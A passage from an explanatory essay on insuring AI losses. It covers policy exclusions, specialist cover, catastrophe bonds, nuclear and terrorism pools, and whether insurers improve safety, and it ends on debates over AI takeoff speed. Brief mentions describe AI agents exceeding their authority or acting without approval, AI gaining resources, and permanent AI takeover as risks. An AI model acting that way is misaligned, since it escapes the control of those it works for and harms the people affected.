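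Insurers also can't easily see how a customer uses AI. This creates moral hazard and adverse selection, in which the firms with the riskiest systems are the keenest to buy insurance. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, judged in 2025 that generative AI clearly failed three of the nine standard tests of insurability. Two of these concerned the size of the largest possible loss and the insurer's lack of information. CSIS gives the third as loss frequency in one place and average loss in another. As a remedy, CSIS recommends licensed inspectors of AI systems, an idea promoted by Fathom, which paid for CSIS's report.

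### The market in late 2026

Most insurance for AI losses comes from policies that don't mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover. For example, if a shop's chatbot gives a customer bad wiring advice and his kitchen burns down, the shop's ordinary liability policy may well pay, because it covers fires the shop is liable for and doesn't exclude those caused by a chatbot's advice.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report, estimates that silent cover accounts for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. Its 37 authors include staff of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, staff of the broker Aon, and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.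 The 90% figure is still believable, because very few firms have bought a separate AI policy.

A firm that relies on silent cover may learn only in court what its policy covers. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 insurers had no duty to defend Meta against thousands of claims over social media addiction. CSIS also mentions a report, written with input from about 700 heads of information security, that advised them to check how their cyber policies define a "user". If the definition includes only employees and contractors, the policy may not cover damage caused by the firm's own runaway AI agent.

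Insurers can now end silent cover by adding an exclusion. Verisk, which writes the standard wording that most American commercial insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The table is based on Verisk's description of them, as reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). "Personal and advertising injury" includes libel and some breaches of privacy.

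| Form | What it removes from cover | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | The kitchen fire, and a chatbot's libel of a rival shop |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | The libel, but not the fire |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate cover for products and completed work | A fire caused by AI-written instructions sold with a heater |

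Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley's would apply to any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a firm could lose its cover because the person suing it mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. A filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion, and the article describes the rollout as limited. When AIG asked for permission to use its exclusions, it said it had no plans to do so. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May that worries about whether AI could be insured would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because insurers were already paying some claims under existing policies and a specialist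 market would develop, as it had for hacking.

Brokers, who arrange insurance for buyers, oppose broad exclusions. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's insurance brokerage, wrote to leading insurers in October that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that Marsh would advise clients to look for cover elsewhere if an insurer did so. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, described claims so far as very limited (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh has a commercial interest in keeping cover easy to buy, but if claims are rare, insurers are reacting mostly to future losses they fear. Verisk is considering another set of exclusions for AI agents.

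Other insurers are selling the cover that these exclusions would remove. Munich Re offers policies of up to $50 million that pay when a model makes more errors than the insurer and customer agreed on. AIUC also offers up to $50 million, and Armilla, a smaller firm, offers up to $25 million. On 2 December, Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) reported that the cyber insurer Coalition had added wording to expand and confirm its cover for AI. From January 2027, Cowbell will sell a separate policy to small and medium-sized American businesses. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes the policy as covering AI agents that exceed their authority or act without the required approval.

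Specialist policies have gaps too. Bloomberg Law warns that some cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Read strictly, the black-box exclusion could apply to every large language model.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic are covered

AI developers want far more cover than any of these policies provide. In an October Wall Street Journal article, also published by Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, George Lewin-Smith said the biggest AI companies were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He runs Testudo, which sells AI insurance, so he benefits from publicity about the shortage.

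Anthropic, which buys insurance, describes the market similarly. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* (2026) reports that when the company applied to sell shares to the public in October, it warned that perhaps no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophe involving its models. Companies list every risk they can think of in these applications, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so we can infer little from the warning about how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is.

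The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Aon's Kevin Kalinich has said that insurers could bear a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but couldn't afford one developer's mistake causing 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

Both developers have therefore considered insuring themselves. They could set aside investors' money or set up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A captive can buy reinsurance, but the developer still pays for any losses the reinsurance doesn't cover. According to EconoFact, Anthropic is using at least some of its own funds to pay the $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

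The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's money on hand at $131 billion. Anthropic could therefore pay for a $100 billion accident today, which makes it much less judgment-proof than the developer in the earlier example, who could lose only $10 billion. But thezvi also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so it may have spent the money before it has to pay for an accident.

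Businesses that build on these models are in a weaker position. Except for intellectual property claims, OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a small firm pays OpenAI $20,000 a year and the firm's AI agent does $5 million of harm to someone else, the firm might recover only $20,000 from OpenAI. The victim could sue OpenAI directly, but would have to show that OpenAI was responsible.

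### Catastrophe bonds and industry pools

Investors other than insurers could also provide money to cover AI losses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets, and the AI developer pays them interest every year. If an AI disaster defined in the bond happens, some or all of the money goes towards the damage and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends.

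The proposal assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want to be paid 10% to 14% a year, because nobody knows the true risk. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, that would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. The article suggests that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. At the same rates, $100 billion of cover would cost developers $10 billion to $14 billion a year and require more money than investors had in all the world's catastrophe bonds in 2025.

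Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes don't usually cause stock market crashes. A serious AI disaster would probably lower the price of AI shares, so investors in a bond covering AI disasters would lose money on it at the same time as their other investments fell. They could protect themselves by betting against AI shares, but that would add to their costs.

The bond also needs a precise rule for when to pay. A court judgment is accurate but may take years. A measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would be faster, but it might happen without much harm or not happen in a disaster. The bond could instead pay when losses across the industry pass a certain total, but then a careless developer would share the cost of its accidents with careful ones.

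Developers could also insure one another through a pool. Each could promise to pay up to $4 billion after a large accident at any of them, so five developers would have $20 billion available without paying premiums in advance. Because each would help pay for its rivals' accidents, they would have a reason to monitor one another. But a disaster at one developer might also ruin confidence in the others, in which case they would owe the money just as their own income fell.

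### How America insures nuclear power

American nuclear operators have had a pool of this kind for half a century. In 1957, private insurers would cover a nuclear plant for at most $60 million, and companies were unwilling to build plants without more protection. Congress responded with the Price–Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and capped liability at the combined amount. It later replaced the government's share for large reactors with payments from the operators. The system now has two layers and a cap:

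1. Operators buy $500 million of liability insurance for each large plant from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies.
2. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the country's large reactors share the excess. They pay up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge if needed for claims and legal costs. With roughly 95 reactors, this comes to almost $16 billion.
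3. Above the total of a little over $16 billion, the industry owes nothing. The Act commits Congress to take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public, but Congress has not set aside money for this.

A $10 billion accident would use up the $500 million policy and cost operators another $100 million per reactor. Operators pay at most about $25 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take about four years. An accident on the scale of Fukushima would exhaust the system, since Japan estimated in 2016 that compensation alone would cost roughly $70 billion.

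The second layer has never had to pay. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, well within the first layer. So the American system has worked for small accidents but is untested for large ones.

The insurers also inspect nuclear plants. American Nuclear Insurers sends its own engineers and shares their reports and recommendations with the operators. A second insurer, which the operators own together, requires its members to join an industry body that does further inspections. When that body's warnings to one company went unheeded, it once took them to the company's board and the federal regulator, which helped get the chief executive fired.

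### The case for copying it

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) argues for a similar system for the most advanced AI models. Trout has since joined AIUC, which sells AI insurance. Under his proposal, developers would be strictly liable for accidents that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. They alone would be liable, so victims wouldn't have to work out which of several companies to sue. The law would cap their liability and require them to insure it.

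Like McCluskey, he thinks compulsory insurance would restrain overconfident developers, whom he expects to get furthest ahead. They would have to pay a premium this year, however safe they think they are. He also expects insurers to pool their money, as they did for nuclear power, because none of them could cover such accidents alone. Insurers in a pool wouldn't have to worry that rivals would copy their safety research or attract their customers with laxer rules.

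The main objection is that a cap on liability subsidizes the developer. If a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. With a cap of $200 billion, a figure Trout mentions, the developer or its insurer bears only $200 million of that, and victims or taxpayers bear the other $800 million.

Trout replies that developers already have a cap, because nobody can pay more than they own. If the legal cap is well above that amount and the developer must insure up to it, the developer answers for more harm than before. This reply is good for a developer with $10 billion but weaker for the richest companies. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* says investors expect to value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion. Its shareholders could have more than $200 billion to lose, at least if the company kept some of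 its value after the accident.

Trout also argues that a much higher cap would probably lead to less AI development rather than more care. But as Shavell showed, a liability rule ought to reduce an activity that does more harm than good. Trout's better argument is that AI may bring the public large benefits that developers can't charge for. A government that believed this could still pay the subsidy openly, so voters knew what it cost.

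Nobody has measured the nuclear subsidy well. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office valued it at about $600,000 per reactor a year, but called the estimate highly uncertain because there was little evidence about the chance of a major accident. Estimating a similar subsidy for AI would be even harder.

Nuclear power also differs from AI in ways that affect the pool. Reactors are in known places, and a meltdown at one usually leaves the others able to pay. CSIS points out that a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses in different places with no shared regulator. Trout's plan avoids part of this problem by making only developers liable. But its pool would have perhaps five companies, compared with 95 reactors in the nuclear pool, and the $200 billion cap is 400 times what insurers now provide for a nuclear plant.

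### Government as the last insurer

A government's one real advantage over private insurers is that it can borrow after a disaster and repay the debt from taxes over decades, so it doesn't have to keep the money ready beforehand. In the example with the shared model, most of the $57,000 premium went to investors for keeping almost $1 billion ready for a bad year. A government could charge a premium much closer to the average loss of $10,000, although taxpayers would then carry the risk.

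Britain and the United States have both done this for terrorism. After IRA bombings in London, Britain set up Pool Re in 1993. Insurers pay premiums into a common fund, and the Treasury has promised to cover claims if the fund runs out. After the September 2001 attacks, private terrorism cover became scarce in the United States, and Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002. The federal government now pays 80% of insurers' losses above a deductible, with total losses capped at $100 billion a year. It charges nothing in advance, though it can recover some of the money later through a levy on policyholders.

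*Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that the American terrorism insurance scheme works in practice as a subsidy and cites evidence of moral hazard, as CSIS reports. The paper favors layered coverage like that for nuclear power. For AI, it sketches about $500 million of private insurance, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions, with government coverage above both. This seems the better design, because developers would lose a lot of their own money before taxpayers lost any. The same report puts the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at around $100 billion, which would leave the government paying most of it.

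Any such scheme has to define what counts as an AI catastrophe. The American terrorism law requires the Treasury secretary to certify an attack, and the Treasury never certified the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. A power cut caused jointly by an AI agent, a criminal and bad maintenance would be harder to classify than a bombing.

### Three groups of losses

| | Examples | Roughly how much cover |
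|---|---|---|
| Insurable now | A driverless car crash, a biased hiring tool, a chatbot's libel, an agent that pays the wrong person | Up to $50 million from one specialist policy, and a few hundred million dollars for a large developer |
| Insurable with public help | A faulty model that harms thousands of firms at once, or an AI cyberattack that cuts power to several states | Tens of billions of dollars from industry, and perhaps $100 billion or more with government money |
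| Beyond any insurer | Human extinction, a permanent AI takeover, a major war | None that victims could rely on |

Ordinary policies already apply to many losses in the first group. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), a law firm's advice to businesses that buy insurance, says that crashes by self-driving vehicles often fit general or product liability policies, and that employment policies may cover a discriminatory hiring tool. Hanson's examples of cars and planes also belong in the first group, although a bad update to a whole fleet could move them into the second.

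The amounts for the second group are guesses, since no insurer or government has offered such cover for AI. Which group a loss belongs to depends on how well insurers understand the risk, as well as on the loss's size. Insurers can pay $50 billion for a hurricane and still refuse to cover an AI developer for $1 billion, because they know much more about hurricanes. Better accident records could move some losses into the first group without any public money. Losses in the third group will stay there, because victims couldn't count on any insurer or government being able to pay.

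Losses can also leave the first group quickly. Most business policies last a year, and an insurer that becomes worried about AI losses can add the CG 40 47 exclusion at the next renewal. A law requiring AI insurance would achieve little if insurers could still exclude AI, so lawmakers would also have to set the minimum that a policy must cover. Insurers might then stop selling to AI companies unless a pool or a government covered the largest losses.

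## Whether insurers make the insured safer

An insurer may be able to make an AI company more careful, although it has no influence over a hurricane. If insurers can do this, Hanson's case for relying on insurance is much stronger. Compulsory cover would help victims get compensation, but most people would prefer to avoid the harm. Cover can also make accidents more likely, through moral hazard.

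Insurance also depends on liability, as the Institute for Law & AI points out in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025). If a company owes nothing for the harm it does, its insurer has no claims to pay and no reason to care how the company behaves.

### How an insurer keeps a customer careful

Suppose a firm's AI agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 million accident, and checking the agent's work for $6,000 a year would halve that chance. The checks would prevent $10,000 of expected harm a year, so a firm that had to pay for its own accidents would buy the checks. It wouldn't buy them if insurance covered the full loss at a fixed premium.

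The insurer could add a deductible, which makes the firm pay the first part of any loss. The checks save the firm 1% of the amount it must cover, so it would buy them only if the deductible exceeded $600,000. With a deductible that high, the firm would bear most of the loss it wanted to insure.

A discount of up to $10,000 for firms that do the checks would work better. The insurer could also make the checks a condition of cover, refuse claims from firms that skipped them, or turn away firms that looked careless. But all of these require the insurer to find out what the firm is doing, which costs money. The table compares this firm with one 100 times larger, assuming that the larger firm costs only ten times as much to inspect.

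| Per year | Small firm | Firm 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm prevented | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Cost of the checks | $6,000 | $600,000 |
| Cost of inspection | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Overall gain or loss | −$1,000 | +$350,000 |

Inspecting the small firm isn't worth it for the insurer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that real insurers behave much like this. They put more effort into one large policy than into the same amount of cover spread over many small ones, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than the rest. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance.

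### Insurers as private regulators

In 2012 the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers can do much of a regulator's job. An insurer already has to estimate how often harm happens and which precautions are worth their cost. Once it has sold a policy, it makes more money if fewer accidents happen. American car insurers ran crash tests long before the federal safety agency did, and later lobbied for compulsory airbags.

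Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often fail to make the insured safer. One reason they give is that if an insurer pays to teach its customers how to prevent fires, a rival that spent nothing can offer those safer customers a lower price. They also object to counting deductibles as regulation, since a deductible is the part of the loss that nobody has insured. That seems right for the $600,000 deductible in the example.

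A further problem is that liability insurers pay for successful claims rather than for harm, so they save as much when a victim can't prove a case as when nobody gets hurt. Trout cites research by Shauhin Talesh, who found that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly coached them to avoid lawsuits, and did much less to improve how employers treated their staff.

Nobody in this debate denies that insurers sometimes make people safer. Even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be quite good at it.

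### Fuel tanks, oil wells and cars

The clearest measurements come from American petrol stations, which store fuel in underground tanks that can leak into water supplies. State funds in Michigan and Illinois paid for clean-ups, but both ran out of money by the mid-1990s. Illinois raised its petrol tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund, so tank owners there had to buy private insurance, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents*.

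*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, by Yin, Kunreuther and Matthew White, uses 14 years of records from individual sites to estimate that switching to private insurance reduced tank leaks by more than 20%. That amounts to over 3,000 fewer leaks in one state over eight years, and more than $400 million saved in clean-up costs and environmental harm. Private insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace leak-prone tanks before they leaked.

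This is good evidence for charging by risk, but it compares private insurance with a state fund, not with owners paying for their own leaks. Many small owners couldn't have paid anyway. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (2011) that fines don't deter small firms that can escape them through bankruptcy. Firms also ignore safety rules when the regulator has too few staff to inspect everyone. Checking that an owner has insurance is much quicker than inspecting the tank.

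Texas provides the best evidence on judgment-proof companies. A 2001 law required oil and gas drillers to buy cover for damage they couldn't pay for themselves. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) compares drillers' violations of water protection rules in the two years before and after the law. Violations fell noticeably among small drillers and hardly changed among large ones. Shavell's theory predicts this difference, because the large drillers already had plenty to lose.

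Some of the improvement came from firms drilling less or closing. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) found that small firms cut production and that most of that production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Drillers had to comply when their licences came up for renewal, and Boomhower's *Online Appendix* found that they couldn't manipulate their renewal dates to delay complying.

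This result supports Hanson's plan, but many Texas drillers complied by buying bonds, which create less moral hazard than insurance. If a driller fails to clean up, the bond company pays the state and can then usually claim the money back from the driller.

The required amounts were also too low. According to the Pulitzer Center (2021), bonds covered only a sixth of Texas's clean-up costs in 2015. Companies can sell old wells to firms with fewer assets to lose. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (2026), Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman find that low-revenue wells are especially likely to go to lower-revenue firms, and that transferred wells are less likely to be plugged. An AI developer might likewise put its riskiest product in a small separate company, so a law requiring insurance would have to cover such transfers.

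Compulsory car insurance has a less encouraging record. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia compared American states from 1970 to 1998 and found that wider insurance coverage led to more traffic deaths. They also estimated that no-fault laws, which restrict lawsuits and make drivers' own insurers pay for their injuries, increased deaths by about 6%. The no-fault estimate is doubtful, because a later RAND review that Trout cites found no conclusive evidence that such laws increase accidents.

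Insurers do more to make drivers safer when they can see how people drive. In a more recent American study by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman, drivers could let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. The drivers who agreed were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer still. Monitoring might have less effect on drivers who don't want to be monitored.

Trout concludes from studies of pollution insurance that insurers reduce harm most when accidents are catastrophic. For frequent, minor pollution, the studies he cites found that insurance had weak benefits or increased pollution. But he counts leaking fuel tanks among the catastrophes, and the leaks avoided in Michigan would have cost only about $130,000 each. Leaks were also common enough for insurers to learn which tanks leaked, so they are weak evidence of how insurers would handle a type of accident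 that had never happened.

### The lesson from cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking, is a closer precedent for AI. When the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together in October 2012 to discuss how to expand the market, many expected insurers to learn which security measures worked, require them, and update the requirements every year. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that the market grew but insurers didn't do this.

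Insurers assessed companies' security mainly through long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, even if it had forgotten to turn this on for some old accounts. Most insurers then set the price by the company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid the same premium. A surge in ransomware attacks in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they raised premiums sharply.

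Some insurers made it harder for companies to learn from attacks. After an attack, lawyers provided by the insurer sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company, because people harmed by the attack might use those findings to prove the company was negligent. This reduced the insurer's losses from that attack but made the next one harder to prevent.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same of AI insurance. Companies hide their AI failures, the technology changes quickly, and few insurers have the expertise to judge whether a model is safe. As evidence, they cite a 2025 IBM survey in which 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those had no access controls on their AI systems. But this seems to support the other side, because access controls are a basic precaution that an insurer could require without understanding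 how the model works.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and generally agree on some requirements, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard.

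Trout adds that even crude pricing can help. If premiums rise with how much a company uses AI, the company has a reason to use less AI where the risk outweighs the benefit. But such premiums give it no reason to use AI more carefully.

He also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. In 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, American insurers paid out only 32.4% of their cyber premiums. This is evidence that they charged enough, but an insurer can make money even as hacking gets worse if it raises prices and excludes the largest attacks. Neither these profits nor Schwarcz and Wolff's history can show whether insured companies suffer fewer break-ins than similar uninsured ones.

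Wolff is much more hopeful about self-driving cars. In the EconoFact interview *Managing AI Risks* (2026), she says that insurers could use crash claims to learn which software tests work, and then require those tests. They would also have a lot of influence over manufacturers, because hardly anyone would buy a car that no insurer would cover. She expects the approach to fail for disinformation, because insurers can't measure the harm, and for rare disasters, because they can't collect enough cases to learn from.

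For these harms, Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests. Trout also supports such rules, because companies that must disclose their failures gain less from hiding them. The United States passed its law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure only in 2022, a decade after the Homeland Security meeting. California's 2025 AI transparency law imposes some of these requirements, but Schwarcz and Wolff note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that it limits penalties to $1 million.

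### A compulsory scheme for the leading developers

Trout doesn't expect an ordinary insurance market to restrain AI developers. He did his research before joining AIUC and without its funding, but his proposals would create demand for the kind of work it does.

He thinks insurers prevent the most harm when they have a few large customers and face losses too big to learn from by waiting for them to happen. He thinks clear liability, preferably strict, also helps because it leaves less to litigate. He favours specialised insurers with few competitors, and above all mutuals, which their customers own.

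The companies building the most advanced AI models meet some of these conditions. There are only a few, and each would need a policy big enough to justify a permanent team of inspectors. But the companies compete fiercely, insurers have few past losses to learn from, and a one-year policy may outlast several versions of the model it covers.

Trout therefore recommends making insurance compulsory only for the leading developers, and only for specified catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or an attack with biological weapons. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover. They couldn't use a captive, because an insurer owned by one developer would be unlikely to stand up to it. The government would encourage the developers to form a mutual, and would threaten to make the insurance industry set up a joint insurer if they didn't.

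He contrasts this with a law that requires many AI companies to buy about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and the richest developers would use their own captive insurers.

Even $2 billion of cover may be too little for a premium discount to change a developer's behaviour. In the earlier example of a $100 billion accident, a fair discount made the $200 million precaution worth buying only if the developer had more than $30 billion of cover.

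The insurer could make the precaution a condition of cover instead. But in a mutual, the developers would have to vote to impose that cost on themselves. Trout thinks they might do so to protect the industry's reputation, as nuclear operators began policing one another after Three Mile Island. He also argues that beyond a certain level, more cover would probably have little effect on safety efforts.

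Competition among AI developers weakens the nuclear comparison. American power companies mostly served separate regions at the time, so an operator that shared a safety lesson didn't lose customers to the company it had helped. AI developers sell to the same customers and might not want rivals' engineers examining their unreleased models. Trout sees this competition as a reason to give an outside body power over developers, but it could also make a mutual insurer difficult to run.

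He acknowledges another danger. An insurer that covered every leading developer could reduce its claims by keeping the whole industry's standards low, because courts in negligence cases often compare a company's precautions with normal practice in its industry. Strict liability would remove this incentive, but American courts are unlikely to adopt it for AI soon, so legislators would probably have to include it in the scheme.

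Insurers would also have to price accidents that have never happened. Trout's best evidence that they can is a 1981 study of nuclear premiums, which implied that insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. A government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. The insurers' figure was closer to the later accident record. However, insurers charge more when they are unsure of a risk, so part of the premium may have reflected uncertainty rather than a better forecast.

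Insurers do worse with dangers they haven't thought of. Before September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Trout therefore proposes that AI insurers search systematically for new threats, perhaps with the government's help.

### Testing AI before insuring it

*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout and the AIUC founders Dattani and Kvist, compares AI insurance with Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer building practices. A fire insurer could see whether a house was brick or wood, but an AI insurer has to run the model to find out how it behaves.

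Insurers often simulate an AI model's work to see how likely it is to make mistakes, according to the Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times. Brokers and insurers told the Journal that they could also require AI developers and users to adopt safeguards as a condition of cover. Trout points out that testing an AI system is fairly cheap, whereas nobody can test a nuclear reactor by causing a meltdown.

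Suppose a shop wants to insure an AI agent that pays refunds. The insurer runs 10,000 simulated conversations, and the agent pays the wrong person in 20 of them. If the shop has 500,000 such conversations a year and the average mistake costs $50, it should expect to lose about $50,000 a year. If the shop improves the agent and a new test finds only five mistakes, the expected loss falls to $12,500. The insurer can then reduce the premium, which gives the shop a reason to improve the agent.

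The same test is far less informative about rare failures. Even if 10,000 simulations produced no mistakes, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, or 150 mistakes a year at this shop. That hardly matters for $50 refunds but would matter a great deal if each mistake let a hacker into a hospital's records.

There is still no good evidence that insurers' tests reduce accidents. Comparing tested firms with untested ones wouldn't show whether the tests work, because careful firms are probably more willing to be tested, just as careful drivers were more willing to let their insurers monitor them. An insurer could learn more by introducing the tests as policies came up for renewal, as Texas did with its drillers. It could then compare accidents at firms that had just renewed with those at firms that hadn't yet.

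### Directors' insurance and the White House accord

Companies also buy insurance that pays legal costs and damages when someone sues their directors or senior managers personally. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a new White House task force on AI, has suggested using this insurance to give force to the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. Six technology companies signed the accord, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors but isn't legally enforceable.

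According to the Hindustan Times, if someone reported a safety problem inside a company under the accord, an insurer could in some circumstances use that report to refuse cover to the company's directors. A director who had ignored a warning about a dangerous model might then have to pay damages personally. That could worry an overconfident manager more than a higher premium for the company would.

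Directors' insurers have a poor record as regulators, though. Trout cites Tom Baker and Sean Griffith, who found that these insurers often failed to take steps that could have reduced corporate misconduct. Many directors' policies also exclude deliberate wrongdoing only after a final court decision, and most lawsuits settle before then.

Sacks's idea could also discourage people from reporting problems. If directors can lose their insurance over a written warning, they have a reason to prefer that nobody writes one, just as the fear of lawsuits can discourage a developer from testing its models. Insurers could reduce this risk by requiring a working reporting system before they cover the directors, and by refusing claims only from directors who hid a warning or did nothing about it.

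## How early safety planning has to start

Insurers, courts and inspectors can deal with a dangerous AI only if they are prepared for it. Hanson agrees that AI will eventually deserve a lot of preparation, but he objects to preparing long before anyone knows what the systems will look like.

### The case for waiting

In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson imagined asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction and police invasions of privacy. They could have founded a field of nuclear conflict studies, but would have had nothing to study. He said people should build up a field just before they need it, and that getting the timescale wrong by a factor of ten would be crazy.

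Waiting lets savings grow, as Hanson argued again in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, and it also gives safety researchers an actual design to work on. Engineers do plan for accidents that never happen. Before they build a nuclear plant, they ask what would happen if a particular pipe burst or strut broke, and then change the plans. But Hanson told AI Impacts that people almost never do this successfully with a sparse, abstract description of a system.

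He also worries about the effect of premature claims. Enthusiasts have said for 50 years that the time for space colonisation is now, so people may ignore them when it finally is. Enthusiasts have made similar claims about robots for even longer. A hundred experts who carefully say that a pipe might break lose credibility if 100,000 fans are shouting that it is about to.

Hanson suggested a tracking system so that people would know when to start planning. He accepts some exceptions, such as weapons treaties that rivals may need to agree on before either side builds the weapon, but he mostly doubts that AI will present many such problems.

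The comparison with the year 1000 holds only if we are centuries early. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, 12 years before Hiroshima. He had no reactor or bomb to examine, yet he assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and later urged other physicists not to publish their results. Whether we are closer to Szilard's position or to that of someone in the year 1000 depends on how soon powerful AI will arrive and how much warning we will get.

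### Big steps, high speed and long leads

How much warning we get depends largely on lumpiness, which is the size of the steps in which AI advances. Lumpiness is easy to confuse with speed, which is how much AI improves in a year, and with a lead, which is how far the best project is ahead of the next. A field can change the world within five years through thousands of small steps, or take one enormous step that every company copies within a month, so that nobody gets far ahead.

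Foom combines a big step, high speed and a long lead. The big step leaves people without warning, and the speed leaves them too little time to respond even if they saw the danger coming. The long lead removes the rivals who are supposed to keep an AI in check.

Lumpiness also affects whether a distant forecast means safety planning can wait. Suppose human-level AI is two centuries away on average. If it depends on one discovery that could come at any time, the chance of it arriving next year is 0.5%, and Hanson accepts that people would then have to start planning early. If it depends on thousands of small advances, it might take 10% more or less than two centuries, and the chance of it arriving next year is practically zero.

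### The argument for a sudden jump

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI's rate of improvement as the effort that goes into improving it, weighted by the skill of whoever does the work, divided by how hard the AI is to improve. The effort grows slowly while people do the research, but once the AI does most of the research, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. Bostrom thought the change would probably be explosive once it began.

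The result depends heavily on whether further improvements get harder. Suppose an AI takes a year to double its ability for the first time. The table shows how long it would need for ten doublings, which would make it about 1,000 times as capable.

| Each further doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| Half as long as the one before | About 2 years |
| The same time | 10 years |
| Twice as long as the one before | 1,023 years |

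Yudkowsky expects something like the first row, or faster. One of his reasons is that human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees' and built on much the same plan, yet humans have gone to the Moon. He infers that a modest improvement in a mind's design can enormously increase what it can do.

Hanson explains the same history through culture. He told AI Impacts that a human who grew up without culture wouldn't be much better off than a chimpanzee, and that small improvements in imitation, motor control and speech let people start accumulating one another's discoveries. This is a good reply to the idea that intelligence has one key ingredient. But in his account, small changes still crossed a threshold and put one species in charge of the planet, which is close to what Yudkowsky fears.

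The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, makes a more recent version of the argument. It expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and to become far more capable as a result.

### Hanson's evidence that progress is smooth

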